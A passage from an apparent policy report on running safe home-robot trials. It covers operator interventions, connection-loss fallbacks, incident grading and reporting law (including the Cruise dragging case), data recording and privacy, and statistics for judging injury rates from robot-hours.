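|---|---|---|---|
| Help | The robot has stopped safely or asked for assistance | An operator opens a stiff drawer for it | Usefulness |
| Correction | The robot is making a mistake that could not cause injury or serious damage | An operator moves a red sock out of the white laundry | Reliability |
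| Rescue | The robot could have caused injury or serious damage without the intervention | An operator stops the base as it backs towards a resident's foot | Safety; also counts as a near miss |

Each entry in the intervention log should give the time, task and software version, who or what was controlling the robot, and how long the supervisor took to act. Two reviewers from outside the trial team would classify the intervention from the video, and if either calls it a rescue, it counts as one. They would also watch a random 2% of the video without interventions, or 48 hours in stage 2, for dangerous movements that the operator missed.

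The log should also separate the hours the robot worked by itself from the hours a person steered it. If operators steered for 600 of the 2,400 hours in stage 2, the trial would have only 1,800 hours of evidence about the robot policy. Operators also make mistakes, which the log should record separately. On one visit in the MIT Technology Review test, Tau's robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

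California's experience with self-driving cars shows why a single total is not enough. For years, the state required companies testing the cars to report disengagements, the times when the self-driving system switched off because of a failure or the test driver took over for safety. Journalists ranked companies by miles per disengagement, even though a takeover that prevented a crash counted the same as a precautionary one and companies differed in what they reported. Apple's report for 2018 gave an average of about one mile between disengagements. Partway through the year, the company had started counting only those it considered important, and by that measure the average was about 2,000 miles.

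Companies could also improve their scores by testing on quiet roads or by letting drivers wait longer before taking over, which makes the tests more dangerous. A home trial would create the same incentive if its operators knew that too many interventions would delay the next stage. The monitoring board should therefore base its decision on rescues and hidden injuries, and the company should never penalise an operator for stopping the robot unnecessarily.

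### Tests before reducing supervision

In the illustrative trial, each operator supervises five robots only after operators have stopped the robot in time in every staged test. Those tests should come without warning during ordinary shifts, including the last half hour. For example, the company could make the robot reach for a harmless foam block that the operator knows it must not touch. Airport security software similarly inserts fake images of weapons into luggage scans. Such tests measure attention and may also help maintain it, because operators see failures more often.

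The run-in before stage 3 allows a second test, in which one operator supervises five robots while five observers each watch one of them. The observers stay silent unless they see real danger, and they log everything the operator misses.

The company also has to test what happens when several robots need help at once. If each of the five robots needs help 5% of the time, independently of the others, then when one needs help, there is a 19% chance that at least one other does too. If each needs help 10% of the time, the chance is 34%. A faulty software update could make all five need help together, so the test should include that case, with each robot holding a safe state until its turn.

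If an operator fails a staged test, or the rate of rescues rises, the company should go back to one operator per robot until it finds the reason.

### When the connection drops

A robot has to detect when its operator is no longer connected. The operator's equipment could send a short signal ten times a second, and the robot could start its fallback if none arrived for half a second. At 0.25 metres a second, the base would roll 12.5 centimetres in that half second.

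The signal should also depend on the operator being present and alert. On the first visit in the MIT Technology Review test, Tau's robot stalled repeatedly and left before the booked hour was over. Newsroom America reports that a Tau co-founder blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. An operator can also faint or walk away while the network is still working. Train drivers have long had to hold down a handle or pedal that stops the train when released, and a robot's operator could have a similar control.

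What the robot does next should depend on what it was doing.

| When the connection drops (illustration) | Response |
|---|---|
| Driving with empty grippers | Brake and stay there |
| Carrying a plate | Stop, then put it on a clear surface within reach; if there is none, hold it still |
| Touching a person | Stop pushing, loosen the grip slowly and keep the base still |
| Under direct control by the operator | Cancel the last command; do not let the robot policy finish the task |

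Using the same fallback in every situation can be dangerous. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, describe a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street because its software started to pull over when it should have stayed still. A home robot that always drove back to its dock could make the same mistake if someone were lying behind it. A two-legged robot, by contrast, may have to sit down before it can safely stop.

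These responses have to run on the robot itself. If the robot's policy runs on a distant server, a lost connection cuts the robot off from both its policy and its supervisor. NEO might be able to keep working through an outage because it has an onboard computer. In the illustrative trial, the robot would stop anyway, because nobody would be watching it. When the connection returned, it would stay still until the operator had looked around the room and a resident had agreed to the restart.

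## Recording and reporting incidents

When an operator restarts a robot after a stop, the company has to decide whether the stop was an incident, how serious it was and whom to tell. If it decides case by case, it will be tempted to call a near miss a routine stop when the next stage of the trial is close. The trial plan should therefore fix the incident categories before the first delivery.

| Category (illustration) | Household example | The company tells the monitoring board |
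|---|---|---|
| Unsafe act, nobody exposed | The robot leaves a blanket on a heater that is off | Weekly |
| Near miss | A pan slides off a shelf and lands beside a resident's foot | Weekly, or within 24 hours if it could have reached level 4 or 5 |
| Level 1: damage | The robot cracks a plate | Weekly |
| Level 2: minor injury | It pinches a finger, which needs a plaster at most | Within 24 hours |
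| Level 3: medical treatment | A resident needs stitches after it breaks a glass | Within 24 hours |
| Level 4: hospital admission or lasting harm | Hot tea scalds a visitor, who needs a skin graft | At once |
| Level 5: death | A resident dies in a fire that the robot started | At once |
| Privacy breach | A remote operator photographs a resident undressing | Within 24 hours |

The line between levels 2 and 3 matters most in practice, because an injury that needs medical treatment sends a stage 2 trial back to stage 1. American workplace rules already define this line in detail. They count a butterfly bandage as first aid and stitches as medical treatment, for example, so a company that copies their list has fewer disputes over how to classify an injury.

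Each event needs a second grade for the worst harm it could plausibly have caused. A knife that lands beside a bare foot causes no injury, but engineers should treat it like a level 4 event when they decide what to fix first. Someone outside the trial team should assign this grade.

Public databases classify incidents more crudely. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which harm could have occurred. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes a kick that caused an engineer pain. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) describes a kick that caused a five-year-old to lose four teeth. Both involve physical harm, so a count of incidents would give them equal weight.

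Privacy breaches have their own row because injury scales don't cover them. In the EU, a company that suffers a breach of personal data generally has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

### Who would hear about a scalded visitor

Suppose a visitor puts a mug of hot tea on the living-room table. The illustrative robot fails to notice her, mistakes the mug for a cold one and spills the tea on her arm. She spends two nights in hospital. The company has gone outside its own operating scope and should tell its monitoring board at once, but it may have no duty to tell a government.

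| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publication | The scalded visitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US standing order on automated vehicles | A crash on a public road that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, hits a pedestrian or cyclist, sets off an airbag or (for self-driving cars) needs a tow truck; some property damage | 5 days; monthly for damage alone | Road-safety agency | Monthly, with redactions | Missed |
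| US workplace-injury rules | An employee's death; a hospital admission, amputation or lost eye | 8 hours for a death; 24 hours for the rest | Occupational Safety and Health Administration | Online database of severe injuries | Missed, unless she was there as someone's employee |
| US consumer-product rules | A defect that could create a substantial hazard; an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | 24 hours | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Usually none before a recall | Caught if the company concludes that the robot is at fault |
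| US medical-device reports | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | Food and Drug Administration | Online database | Missed, unless the robot is a medical device |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A death, serious harm to health or property, or certain other serious incidents, involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread | National market surveillance authority | None required for single reports | Probably missed |

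The consumer-product rule comes closest in the United States, but it depends on the company's own judgement. The company may take up to ten working days to investigate whether it has anything to report, and could decide that one spilled mug was bad luck rather than a sign of a defect. If the visitor were a carer employed by an agency, the workplace rule would apply, and her employer would have to report her hospital admission to a federal regulator.

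In the EU, the incident-reporting rule in Article 73 of the AI Act would apply only if the robot counted as high-risk, which is doubtful for a robot that tidies up. Article 73 was due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for products such as machinery. The General Product Safety Regulation is more likely to cover a scald. Since December 2024 it has required manufacturers to report, without undue delay, accidents that cause death or serious harm to health.

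Medical-device law requires a doctor testing an unapproved device to report any unexpected serious harm to the sponsor and the ethics committee within ten working days. A home trial could similarly require reports to the people who approved the test, but with a shorter deadline.

### The road-safety agency's standing order

The order on automated vehicles is the best model for a robot law, even though it would not cover the scald. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first issued it in 2021, and the current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It binds only the companies the agency names, and covers crashes in which the automated system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. This stops a company from leaving out a crash because its software handed control to the driver just before impact. A robot law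 would need the same provision for remote operators who take over at the last second.

The reporting deadline starts when the company receives notice of an incident, including through a complaint, lawsuit or news story, even if it has not yet verified the facts. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

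In 2025 NHTSA dropped its one-day deadline for reporting the worst crashes. It also stopped requiring a monthly form from companies with nothing to report, though California's 2026 rules still require one.

In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (May 2026), NHTSA asked to keep the order unchanged for three more years and said it planned to turn it into a permanent regulation. After receiving fourteen comments, the agency rejected proposals to collect near misses and total mileage because of the extra work for companies. It also declined to add independent checks of the reports, partly because they would delay its access to the information.

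NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours of work, with one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer manager. If stage 3 of the illustrative trial produced 150 near misses, reports of that length would take 300 hours, an eighth of the 2,400 hours that remote operators spend on the stage. A ten-minute form would therefore be sensible for most near misses.

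First reports are often incomplete. NHTSA expects that companies will update about 4% of their five-day reports on self-driving cars and 9% of those on driver assistance. A robot trial would probably need more updates, because a bruise can turn out to be a fracture and residents may find damage days later.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had a duty to report incidents, and its cars carried many cameras. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and began to pull the car over to the kerb, dragging her about six metres underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

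Cruise's staff met officials the next day. By then more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to the law firm Cruise later hired to investigate. The firm found that staff tried to play the full video to officials over a poor internet connection and relied on it to show what happened after the first stop, rather than telling them. California's DMV said it saw only the part up to that stop and learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

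The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger and the misleading account. In 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission fined the company $112,500, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty. Cruise also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

Those penalties come to about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of the more than $10 billion that General Motors spent on Cruise before it stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because its cars could no longer carry passengers in California without a driver. American home-robot companies don't operate under a permit like this, so they can't be penalized in the same way.

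The officials had difficulty because they depended on Cruise to show them the recording. A longer deadline would not have helped, since the company had the facts on the first morning. In a home trial, the monitoring board should automatically receive its own copy of the data from every level 3 or worse incident, before the company prepares a presentation.

### Kicks at robot shows, and a lawsuit

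The best-documented recent injury from a humanoid happened at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei, China, on 12 November 2025. 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部* (2026) reports that a kindergarten group was standing around a robot when it took two steps forward and made a spinning kick that hit a five-year-old girl on the upper lip. The kick knocked out one front tooth and loosened another, and two more fell out during treatment. Doctors stitched her lip, which still has a visible scar. On the scale above, the injury would have started at level 3 and moved to level 4.

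The museum said the operator, who worked for a contractor, had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot incorrectly during a rehearsal. The girl's mother replied that the robot had no barrier around it. She had watched the museum's security video several times, but said her requests for the robot's running log, the operator's training records and an investigation report had gone unanswered. The machine-written OECD entry attributes the incident to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior". The security video can show where the foot went, but only the log could show whether the operator selected the kick deliberately, selected it by mistake, or pressed something else.

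Most people heard about the case nine months after the incident, when the family was still arguing over compensation. The two sides settled within days of the news coverage. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) quotes a representative of the contractor confirming that Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, had made the robot. In the same article, the manager of an amusement park with its own robots says that the industry has no common standard and that operators do not know what would count as compliance.

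In June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach in Xinjiang. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* reports that he was not seriously hurt and that his mother criticised the staff for responding slowly. It identifies the robot as a Unitree G1. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, compiled from five press reports, describes it only as a likely G1 and adds that nobody established the cause. Without the robot's data, we can only guess whether the operator made a mistake or the software failed.

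Both robots were performing for crowds, so these cases are little help in estimating how often a robot would hurt someone while folding laundry. They do show that not much evidence survives when nobody is required to keep it.

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure dismissed several of his safety concerns because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). His lawyer says Figure fired him in September, days after he warned its chief executive and chief engineer that the robots could "fracture a human skull" (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired*, 2025). According to the news aggregator AllMind, Figure denies the claims and says it fired him for poor performance.

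The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. If that is true, grading incidents only by actual harm would have put this one at level 1 damage, the same as a cracked plate. Whatever the court decides, a trial's engineers need a way to reach the monitoring board without going through their managers, and a contract that protects them when they use it.

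### What the robot must record

In 2017, the roboticists Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The box would continuously store time-stamped sensor readings, the robot's decisions and its internal state. Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues published a draft open standard for such boxes in social robots in 2022. One of their examples is a care robot found wandering while its owner lies collapsed on the floor. Her family would want to know whether the robot caused the fall and why it did not call for help.

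Such a recorder only supplies evidence. Winfield and colleagues also want investigators who can interview witnesses and examine the home, and they proposed practising on mock accidents with volunteers as witnesses. A team planning a home trial could do this cheaply in a mock apartment before stage 1, and would learn whether investigators can answer the obvious questions from the robot's logs.

Robots that run on foundation models need more kinds of records, because a fault in any of their parts could have caused the tea to spill. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides such a robot into seven parts: perception, planning, policy, motion control, physical execution, the software that passes messages between them, and outside services such as cloud servers.

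| Record | What it would reveal about the scald (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Camera images and force readings | Whether the visitor and the steam were in view |
| The instruction, in its exact words, and who gave it | Whether someone asked the robot to clear the table |
| The plan, and the result of each scope check | Whether the check approved the mug |
| Target positions, motor commands and actual joint positions | Whether the policy aimed badly or a motor overshot |
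| Version and settings of every model | Which software to test again |
| The operator's commands, and the picture on his screen | Who was in control, and what he could see |
| Clock times and network delays | Whether a stop command arrived too late |

A robot policy follows no written rules, so an engineer cannot find the cause of a movement just by reading the log. She can instead feed the same images and instruction back into the same version of the policy, check whether it produces the same movement, and then change one thing at a time, such as moving the mug away from the table's edge, until the dangerous movement disappears. These tests provide better evidence than asking the robot's language model why it spilled the tea, because its answer may sound convincing but be unrelated to the calculation that moved the arm.

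Many policies start each calculation from random numbers, so exact replay requires the recorder to store those too. If the model runs on a supplier's server, the company needs a contract that requires the supplier to keep the old version available. The recorded images must also match what the policy received, since compression can alter details that affected its choice. Three 640-by-480-pixel cameras taking ten pictures a second produce about 100 gigabytes an hour without compression. That is too much to keep for 14,700 robot-hours, but ten minutes around an incident would take about 17 gigabytes.

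### Evidence against privacy

A recorder that captures enough to explain every accident also films everything else in the home. This conflict between investigating accidents and protecting privacy is worst for visitors, whom the trial promised not to record. The scalded visitor appears in the recording only because the robot failed to detect her and switch to guest mode.

The trial can reduce the conflict between protecting privacy and preserving evidence by keeping some data longer than others. Joint positions, forces, commands and software versions reveal much less than video, so the company can keep them for the whole trial. They are still personal data, since they show when someone was at home and what she asked for. The robot would store raw images in encrypted form and overwrite them after 72 hours unless someone reports an incident or the robot detects one, such as a sudden force on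 an arm. Some evidence would still be lost, because a resident may not mention a bruise until the following week.

Blurring faces before storage alters the images an investigator needs to replay an incident, so it is better to seal the unblurred images and have an outside custodian hold the key. The company and the board would need a written reason to open them, and the custodian would log every viewing.

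The injured person should get a copy of the parts of the recording that concern her, with other people blurred, since it may be the only proof of her claim. She may also want the company to delete the recording. European law lets a company refuse to erase data that someone needs for a legal claim, and she should know this before she joins the trial or enters the room.

### Missing reports and missing hours

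An incident form is only useful if people fill it in. When NHTSA renewed its crash-reporting order in 2025, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports complained in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the new version did not "meaningfully address underreporting by companies". NHTSA replies that it checks companies' reports against police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. Those checks work for crashes on public streets, where there are witnesses. When a home robot burns a carer's hand, the only people who know may be the carer and the client, and the client may not want to report a robot they like.

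A trial can estimate how many incidents it is missing by collecting reports in two ways. Suppose residents' diaries contain 20 near misses and a separate review of the robots' logs finds 30, with 12 events on both lists. The review found 12 of the 20 events in the diaries, or 60%. If it found 60% of all near misses, there were 30 / 0.6 = 50. The two lists together contain only 38 different events, so about 12 are on neither. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. The estimate is too low when both lists tend to miss the same events, such as a blanket left unnoticed on a cold heater.

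Counts can also be too high. NHTSA warns that a crash may appear twice in its charts when two companies report it and the agency cannot match the reports.

Public counts of robot injuries also omit hours of use. 中国新闻周刊 reports several cases in 2026 of robots hurting children or elderly people at shows. It also cites an estimate that China's robot rental market would grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026. If the number of shows grew at a similar rate, injuries could have tripled even as each show became safer. NHTSA's crash data have the same weakness, and the agency says it did not design them for comparing companies. If one robot maker reports 12 injuries in 60,000 robot-hours and another reports three in 5,000, the second has fewer injuries but three times the injury rate.

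### Learning from pilots' mistakes

Aviation regulators can encourage pilots to report near misses by protecting those who do from some penalties. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American pilots. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace can send NASA a confidential report. NASA removes names and other identifying details, looks for patterns and publishes warnings. The FAA will usually waive the penalty for an unintended violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

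NASA runs the scheme because pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. A robot scheme would need a similar go-between, perhaps a university or a public laboratory, that neither sells robots nor punishes the companies that do. It could tell every company about a problem, such as grippers that tend to drop wet glasses, without naming the company that discovered it.

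Aviation's model of incident reporting suits robots poorly for two reasons. First, pilots can recognise a near miss, and immunity encourages them to report it because it protects their licence. A resident may see nothing odd about a towel on a toaster and gains nothing from immunity. Remote operators and field engineers would be the best reporters, but they mostly need protection from their employer. Second, anonymity is harder to achieve in an industry with few products. A report about a humanoid with a ring of light on its head, for example, would identify 1X. The go-between would have to leave out such details or wait until several companies had reported similar events.

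Researchers cannot calculate an injury rate from voluntary reports, because nobody knows what share of events people report. A confidential, voluntary reporting scheme should therefore supplement compulsory injury reports, not replace them.

### Secrecy and liability

Manufacturers have reasonable grounds to keep some details secret. From a detailed account of an accident, competitors could learn what a robot's sensors can detect, and a burglar could learn the layout of a home. To protect trade secrets, NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for only three items: the name of the automation version, whether the car was within its permitted conditions, and the written narrative. The narrative is often the most useful part, so a robot rule would do better to require both a full confidential version and a short public one with personal details removed.

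Lawyers also worry that a prompt report will become evidence in a lawsuit. Under American consumer-product rules, a company can report a possible hazard without admitting that its product is defective. Aviation law goes further and bars courts from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash in claims for damages, although the underlying facts remain available. A robot law could similarly protect an investigator's opinion while letting an injured visitor use the robot's log to show how the tea spilled on her arm.

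This protection needs a limit, because otherwise a company could label every awkward fact as part of a safety investigation. Settlements can also hide incidents. If the scalded visitor accepts money in return for silence, other households with the same robot may never learn how she was hurt. The trial agreement should let her keep her name and the sum private, but the company should have to report the incident whether or not she settles.

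## How many robot-hours are enough

If every injury in the illustrative trial reaches the monitoring board, the board can calculate the number of injuries per robot-hour. But the result it most hopes for, zero injuries, is also the hardest to interpret. Zero injuries in the 300 hours of stage 1 could mean that the robot is harmless, but a robot that injures someone once every 300 hours on average would also have a 37% chance of that result.

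### The rule of three

Assume that a robot causes injuries at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that an injury in one hour makes an injury in the next neither more nor less likely. Its chance of causing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). Statisticians usually reject any rate that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that survives this test is the 95% upper limit:

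e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

The "rule of three" gets its name from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that no patient had during a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

| Clean run (illustration) | Rules out more than one injury per | A home using the robot 4 hours a day could still see one every |
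|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: 300 hours | 100 hours | 25 days |
| Stage 2: 2,400 hours | 800 hours | 200 days |
| Stage 3: 12,000 hours | 4,000 hours | 2.7 years |
| 250 months of stage 3: 3 million hours | 1 million hours | 685 years |

The last column gives the worst case consistent with an incident-free trial, and the real robot may be far safer. But if 10,000 families each used a robot for four hours a day, and each robot injured someone once every 4,000 hours of use, the robots would injure ten people a day.

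With one injury in stage 3, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the board can rule out only rates above one per 2,500 hours. A robot with a true rate of one per 12,000 hours, three times better than the limit, would still have a 63% chance of injuring somebody during the stage. To have a 90% chance of completing stage 3 without an injury, a robot would need a true rate of about one per 114,000 hours. A board that insists on zero injuries will therefore fail many good robots. For minor injuries, the board could set a looser limit and allow a few. With up to six in 12,000 hours, the company could still show a rate below one per 1,000 hours.

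The rule also works only if someone would have noticed an injury. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thoroughly the researchers behind any "zero events" result looked for harm, how many people they studied, and for how long. If the board hears about only 60% of injuries, 12,000 hours without a reported injury count as only 7,200, and the upper limit on the injury rate rises to one per 2,400 hours. The 5% figure holds only if the board judges the count once, at the end, because repeated checks need a different calculation.

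### What driverless cars needed

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

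Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate an autonomous vehicle's safety before sale, at least for deaths and injuries. Yet California requires only 50,000 miles at each step, and no other state sets a mileage requirement, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*.

The injury rate a trial can rule out also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence when it tests components, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for trials with no events that works at any confidence level. At 50%, a stage 3 with no injuries would seem to rule out rates above one injury per 17,300 hours, which is less than a quarter of the limit at 95%. The company should set the level before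 the trial begins.

Good evidence on driverless cars came only after companies had put them into service. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. It compared crashes from Waymo's federal reports with human drivers' crashes from police records, matching vehicle types, road types and locations. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes per mile that caused any injury, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. Their rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections was 96% lower, and no type of crash was significantly more common. Driving 56.7 million miles at 20 miles an hour takes 2.8 million hours, about 190 times the length of the illustrative trial.

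The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar result using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They discarded 78% as too minor. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer with injuries.

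By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, close to the distance in the RAND calculation. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, but says it still has too few miles for a statistical result on deaths alone. It pools miles from all its software releases because separating them would weaken the statistics. A home-robot company that pooled its hours this way would be including hours from software it no longer uses.

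### Injuries per hour of housework

Home robots have no ready-made benchmark like the human driver for self-driving cars. The nearest figures come from surveys of injuries at home. Ferrante, Marinaccio and Iavicoli (2014), in *Epidemiological Risk Analysis of Home Injuries in Italy (1999–2006)*, found 5.2 injuries a year per 100 residents. *A web-based prospective cohort study of home, leisure, school and sports injuries* estimated 8.5 a year per 100 people in France, but this includes injuries away from home. The French rates were highest among children and people over 70.

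These figures are per year, and the hourly rate depends heavily on which hours one counts. If Italians spend ten waking hours a day at home, they have one injury every 70,000 hours. If all the injuries happened during two daily hours of housework, the rate would be one every 14,000 hours. The true figure for housework is probably in between.

Paid work has better injury records. *Nonfatal Occupational Injury Rates and Musculoskeletal Symptoms among Housekeeping Employees*, a study of a Texas hospital, reports injuries per 200,000 hours, the standard American unit, which is what 100 full-time employees work in a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported about 2.4 injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours among private employers in 2023, or one every 83,000 hours. This excludes cases that needed only first aid.

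Stage 3 with no injuries would rule out only injury rates above one per 4,000 hours, so it could not show that the robot matches any of these baselines. Showing that the rate is below one injury per 70,000 hours would take 210,000 hours without an injury, or 17.5 months with 100 homes. That is long but not unreasonable, and a company with 1,000 homes could do it in under two months.

Even then, the comparison could make the robot look safer than it is. A robotaxi replaces a trip that someone would otherwise have driven, and it may take a person out of danger. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly half of the driverless Waymo cars in reportable crashes were empty. A home robot often adds risk for people who would not have been doing the chore. A robot that folds laundry for a resident spares her a small risk of a sore back, but it also moves around her flatmate, who faced almost no risk while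 reading on the sofa.

Differences in speed also distort the comparison. If a robot takes an hour to do a chore that takes a person ten minutes, its hourly injury rate must be one-sixth of the person's to cause the same number of injuries per chore. The robot in the example also does only the less dangerous parts of housework, with no ladders, knives or hot pans, so its injury rate should be well below the housework average.

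The 100 homes that wait for their robots in stage 3 would be a fairer comparison. But at the Italian rate, with two adults in each home, they would have about one injury in total in 30 days, which is too few for a useful comparison. The board will probably have to choose an absolute limit and defend it, using the baselines only as a rough guide.

### Hours in the same home are alike

The rule of three treats every robot-hour as an independent test, but a robot that works safely in a flat on Monday is likely to meet the same furniture and people on Tuesday. Suppose one home in 40 has some feature, such as a loose rug, that leads the robot to injure someone every 100 hours, and the robot is harmless everywhere else. Averaged across all homes, it injures one person every 4,000 hours. Under the rule, such a robot has a 5% chance of completing stage 3 without injuring anyone. Its real chance is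 17%, because a trial of 100 homes would include only two or three with the feature on average, and may include fewer.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which says how many times too large the apparent sample is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of hours per home, and ρ is the correlation between hours in the same home. ρ is 0 if hours in the same home are no more alike than hours in different homes, and 1 if they are identical. In the rug example, ρ is about 0.01. Stage 3 has 120 hours per home, so the design effect is 1 + 119 × 0.01 = 2.19, and the 12,000 hours give as much information as about 5,500 independent hours. If no injuries occur, the upper limit on the injury rate therefore rises from one per 4,000 hours to one per 1,800.

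The real correlation for home robots is unknown, and the result is sensitive to it. At a correlation of 0.05, stage 3 would count as only 1,700 hours. The company could estimate the correlation for common events such as near misses, but the correlation for injuries might differ.

Adding homes helps more than lengthening visits. At a correlation of 0.01, 200 homes for 15 days would provide about 7,500 effective hours instead of 5,500, but would require twice as many installations and leave less time to see whether residents grow careless. At that correlation, 100 homes could never provide more than 10,000 effective hours, however long the trial ran. The figure of 250 months in the table above is therefore too optimistic, since a company would need tens of thousands of homes to collect 3 million effective hours.

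### Quotas for rare situations

An overall rate can also hide how little data the trial has on a particular group or situation. The rule of three applies to subgroups too. Disabled adults live in ten of the stage 3 homes, which provide 1,200 hours, so recording no events there would rule out only rates above one per 400 hours, before any correction for clustering. Waymo's data had a similar gap even after 50 million miles. Teoh and colleagues counted three reportable crashes with cyclists, which is consistent with a rate anywhere from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times it.

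Waiting for rare situations is slow, so the trial plan should set a minimum number of each and let engineers stage those that don't occur often enough in homes. For example, if a robot encounters a lamp cord caught around a glass pitcher once every 500 hours, stage 3 will include about 24 cases. Even if the robot handles all 24 without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 12%. With 300 clean runs in a mock apartment, the company could rule out failure rates above 1%. Combined with the frequency measured in homes, that would mean less than one broken pitcher from this cause per 50,000 robot-hours, a much tighter limit than stage 3 could establish by waiting for cases to occur. This result holds only if the staged cords resemble the ones in people's homes.

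Researchers already test self-driving cars this way. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track, so finding its failures did not require crashes on public roads. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed dangerous situations that were previously unknown for that system.

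### When near misses predict injuries

Near misses are an appealing measure because they are much more common than injuries. In 1931 the American insurance engineer Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. At that ratio, 150 near misses in stage 3 would correspond to half a major injury.

But there is no reason to expect a factory ratio from 1931 to hold for a robot. Waymo's figures show how much such a ratio can change when a machine takes over. Among human drivers in its cities, about one crash causes a serious injury or death for every eight that set off an airbag. Waymo's cars had about 80 airbag crashes in 271.3 million miles, so the human ratio would predict ten crashes with a serious injury or death, but they had about three. Both kinds of crash were much rarer than with human drivers, so the drop in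 airbag crashes correctly indicated a drop in serious ones, but the estimate based on the human ratio was about three times too high.

With a robot the error could easily go the other way. A software change that stops the robot from bumping into chairs might halve its near misses but do nothing about blankets on heaters. The company should therefore count each type of near miss separately and test whether the homes and tasks with more of them also have more injuries. Stage 3 might have enough pinched fingers to test this for near misses involving the grippers, but it will not have enough fires to test it for fire hazards. Until someone shows the link, the company should still use near misses to find faults to fix, but treat a fall in near misses as weak evidence that injuries have fallen.

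### Counting earlier evidence

By stage 3 the company has already run the robot in mock apartments and in 25 homes. Bayesian statistics offers a way to include what people knew before. The board writes down its belief about the injury rate, called the prior, and then updates it with the results. A simple method is to express the prior as if it were earlier experience, say one injury in 2,000 hours, and add the trial's injuries and hours to it:

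new estimate = (prior injuries + trial injuries) / (prior hours + trial hours)

| Estimated rate (illustration) | Cautious prior | Optimistic prior |
|---|---|---|
| Before stage 3 | 1 per 2,000 hours | 1 per 100,000 hours |
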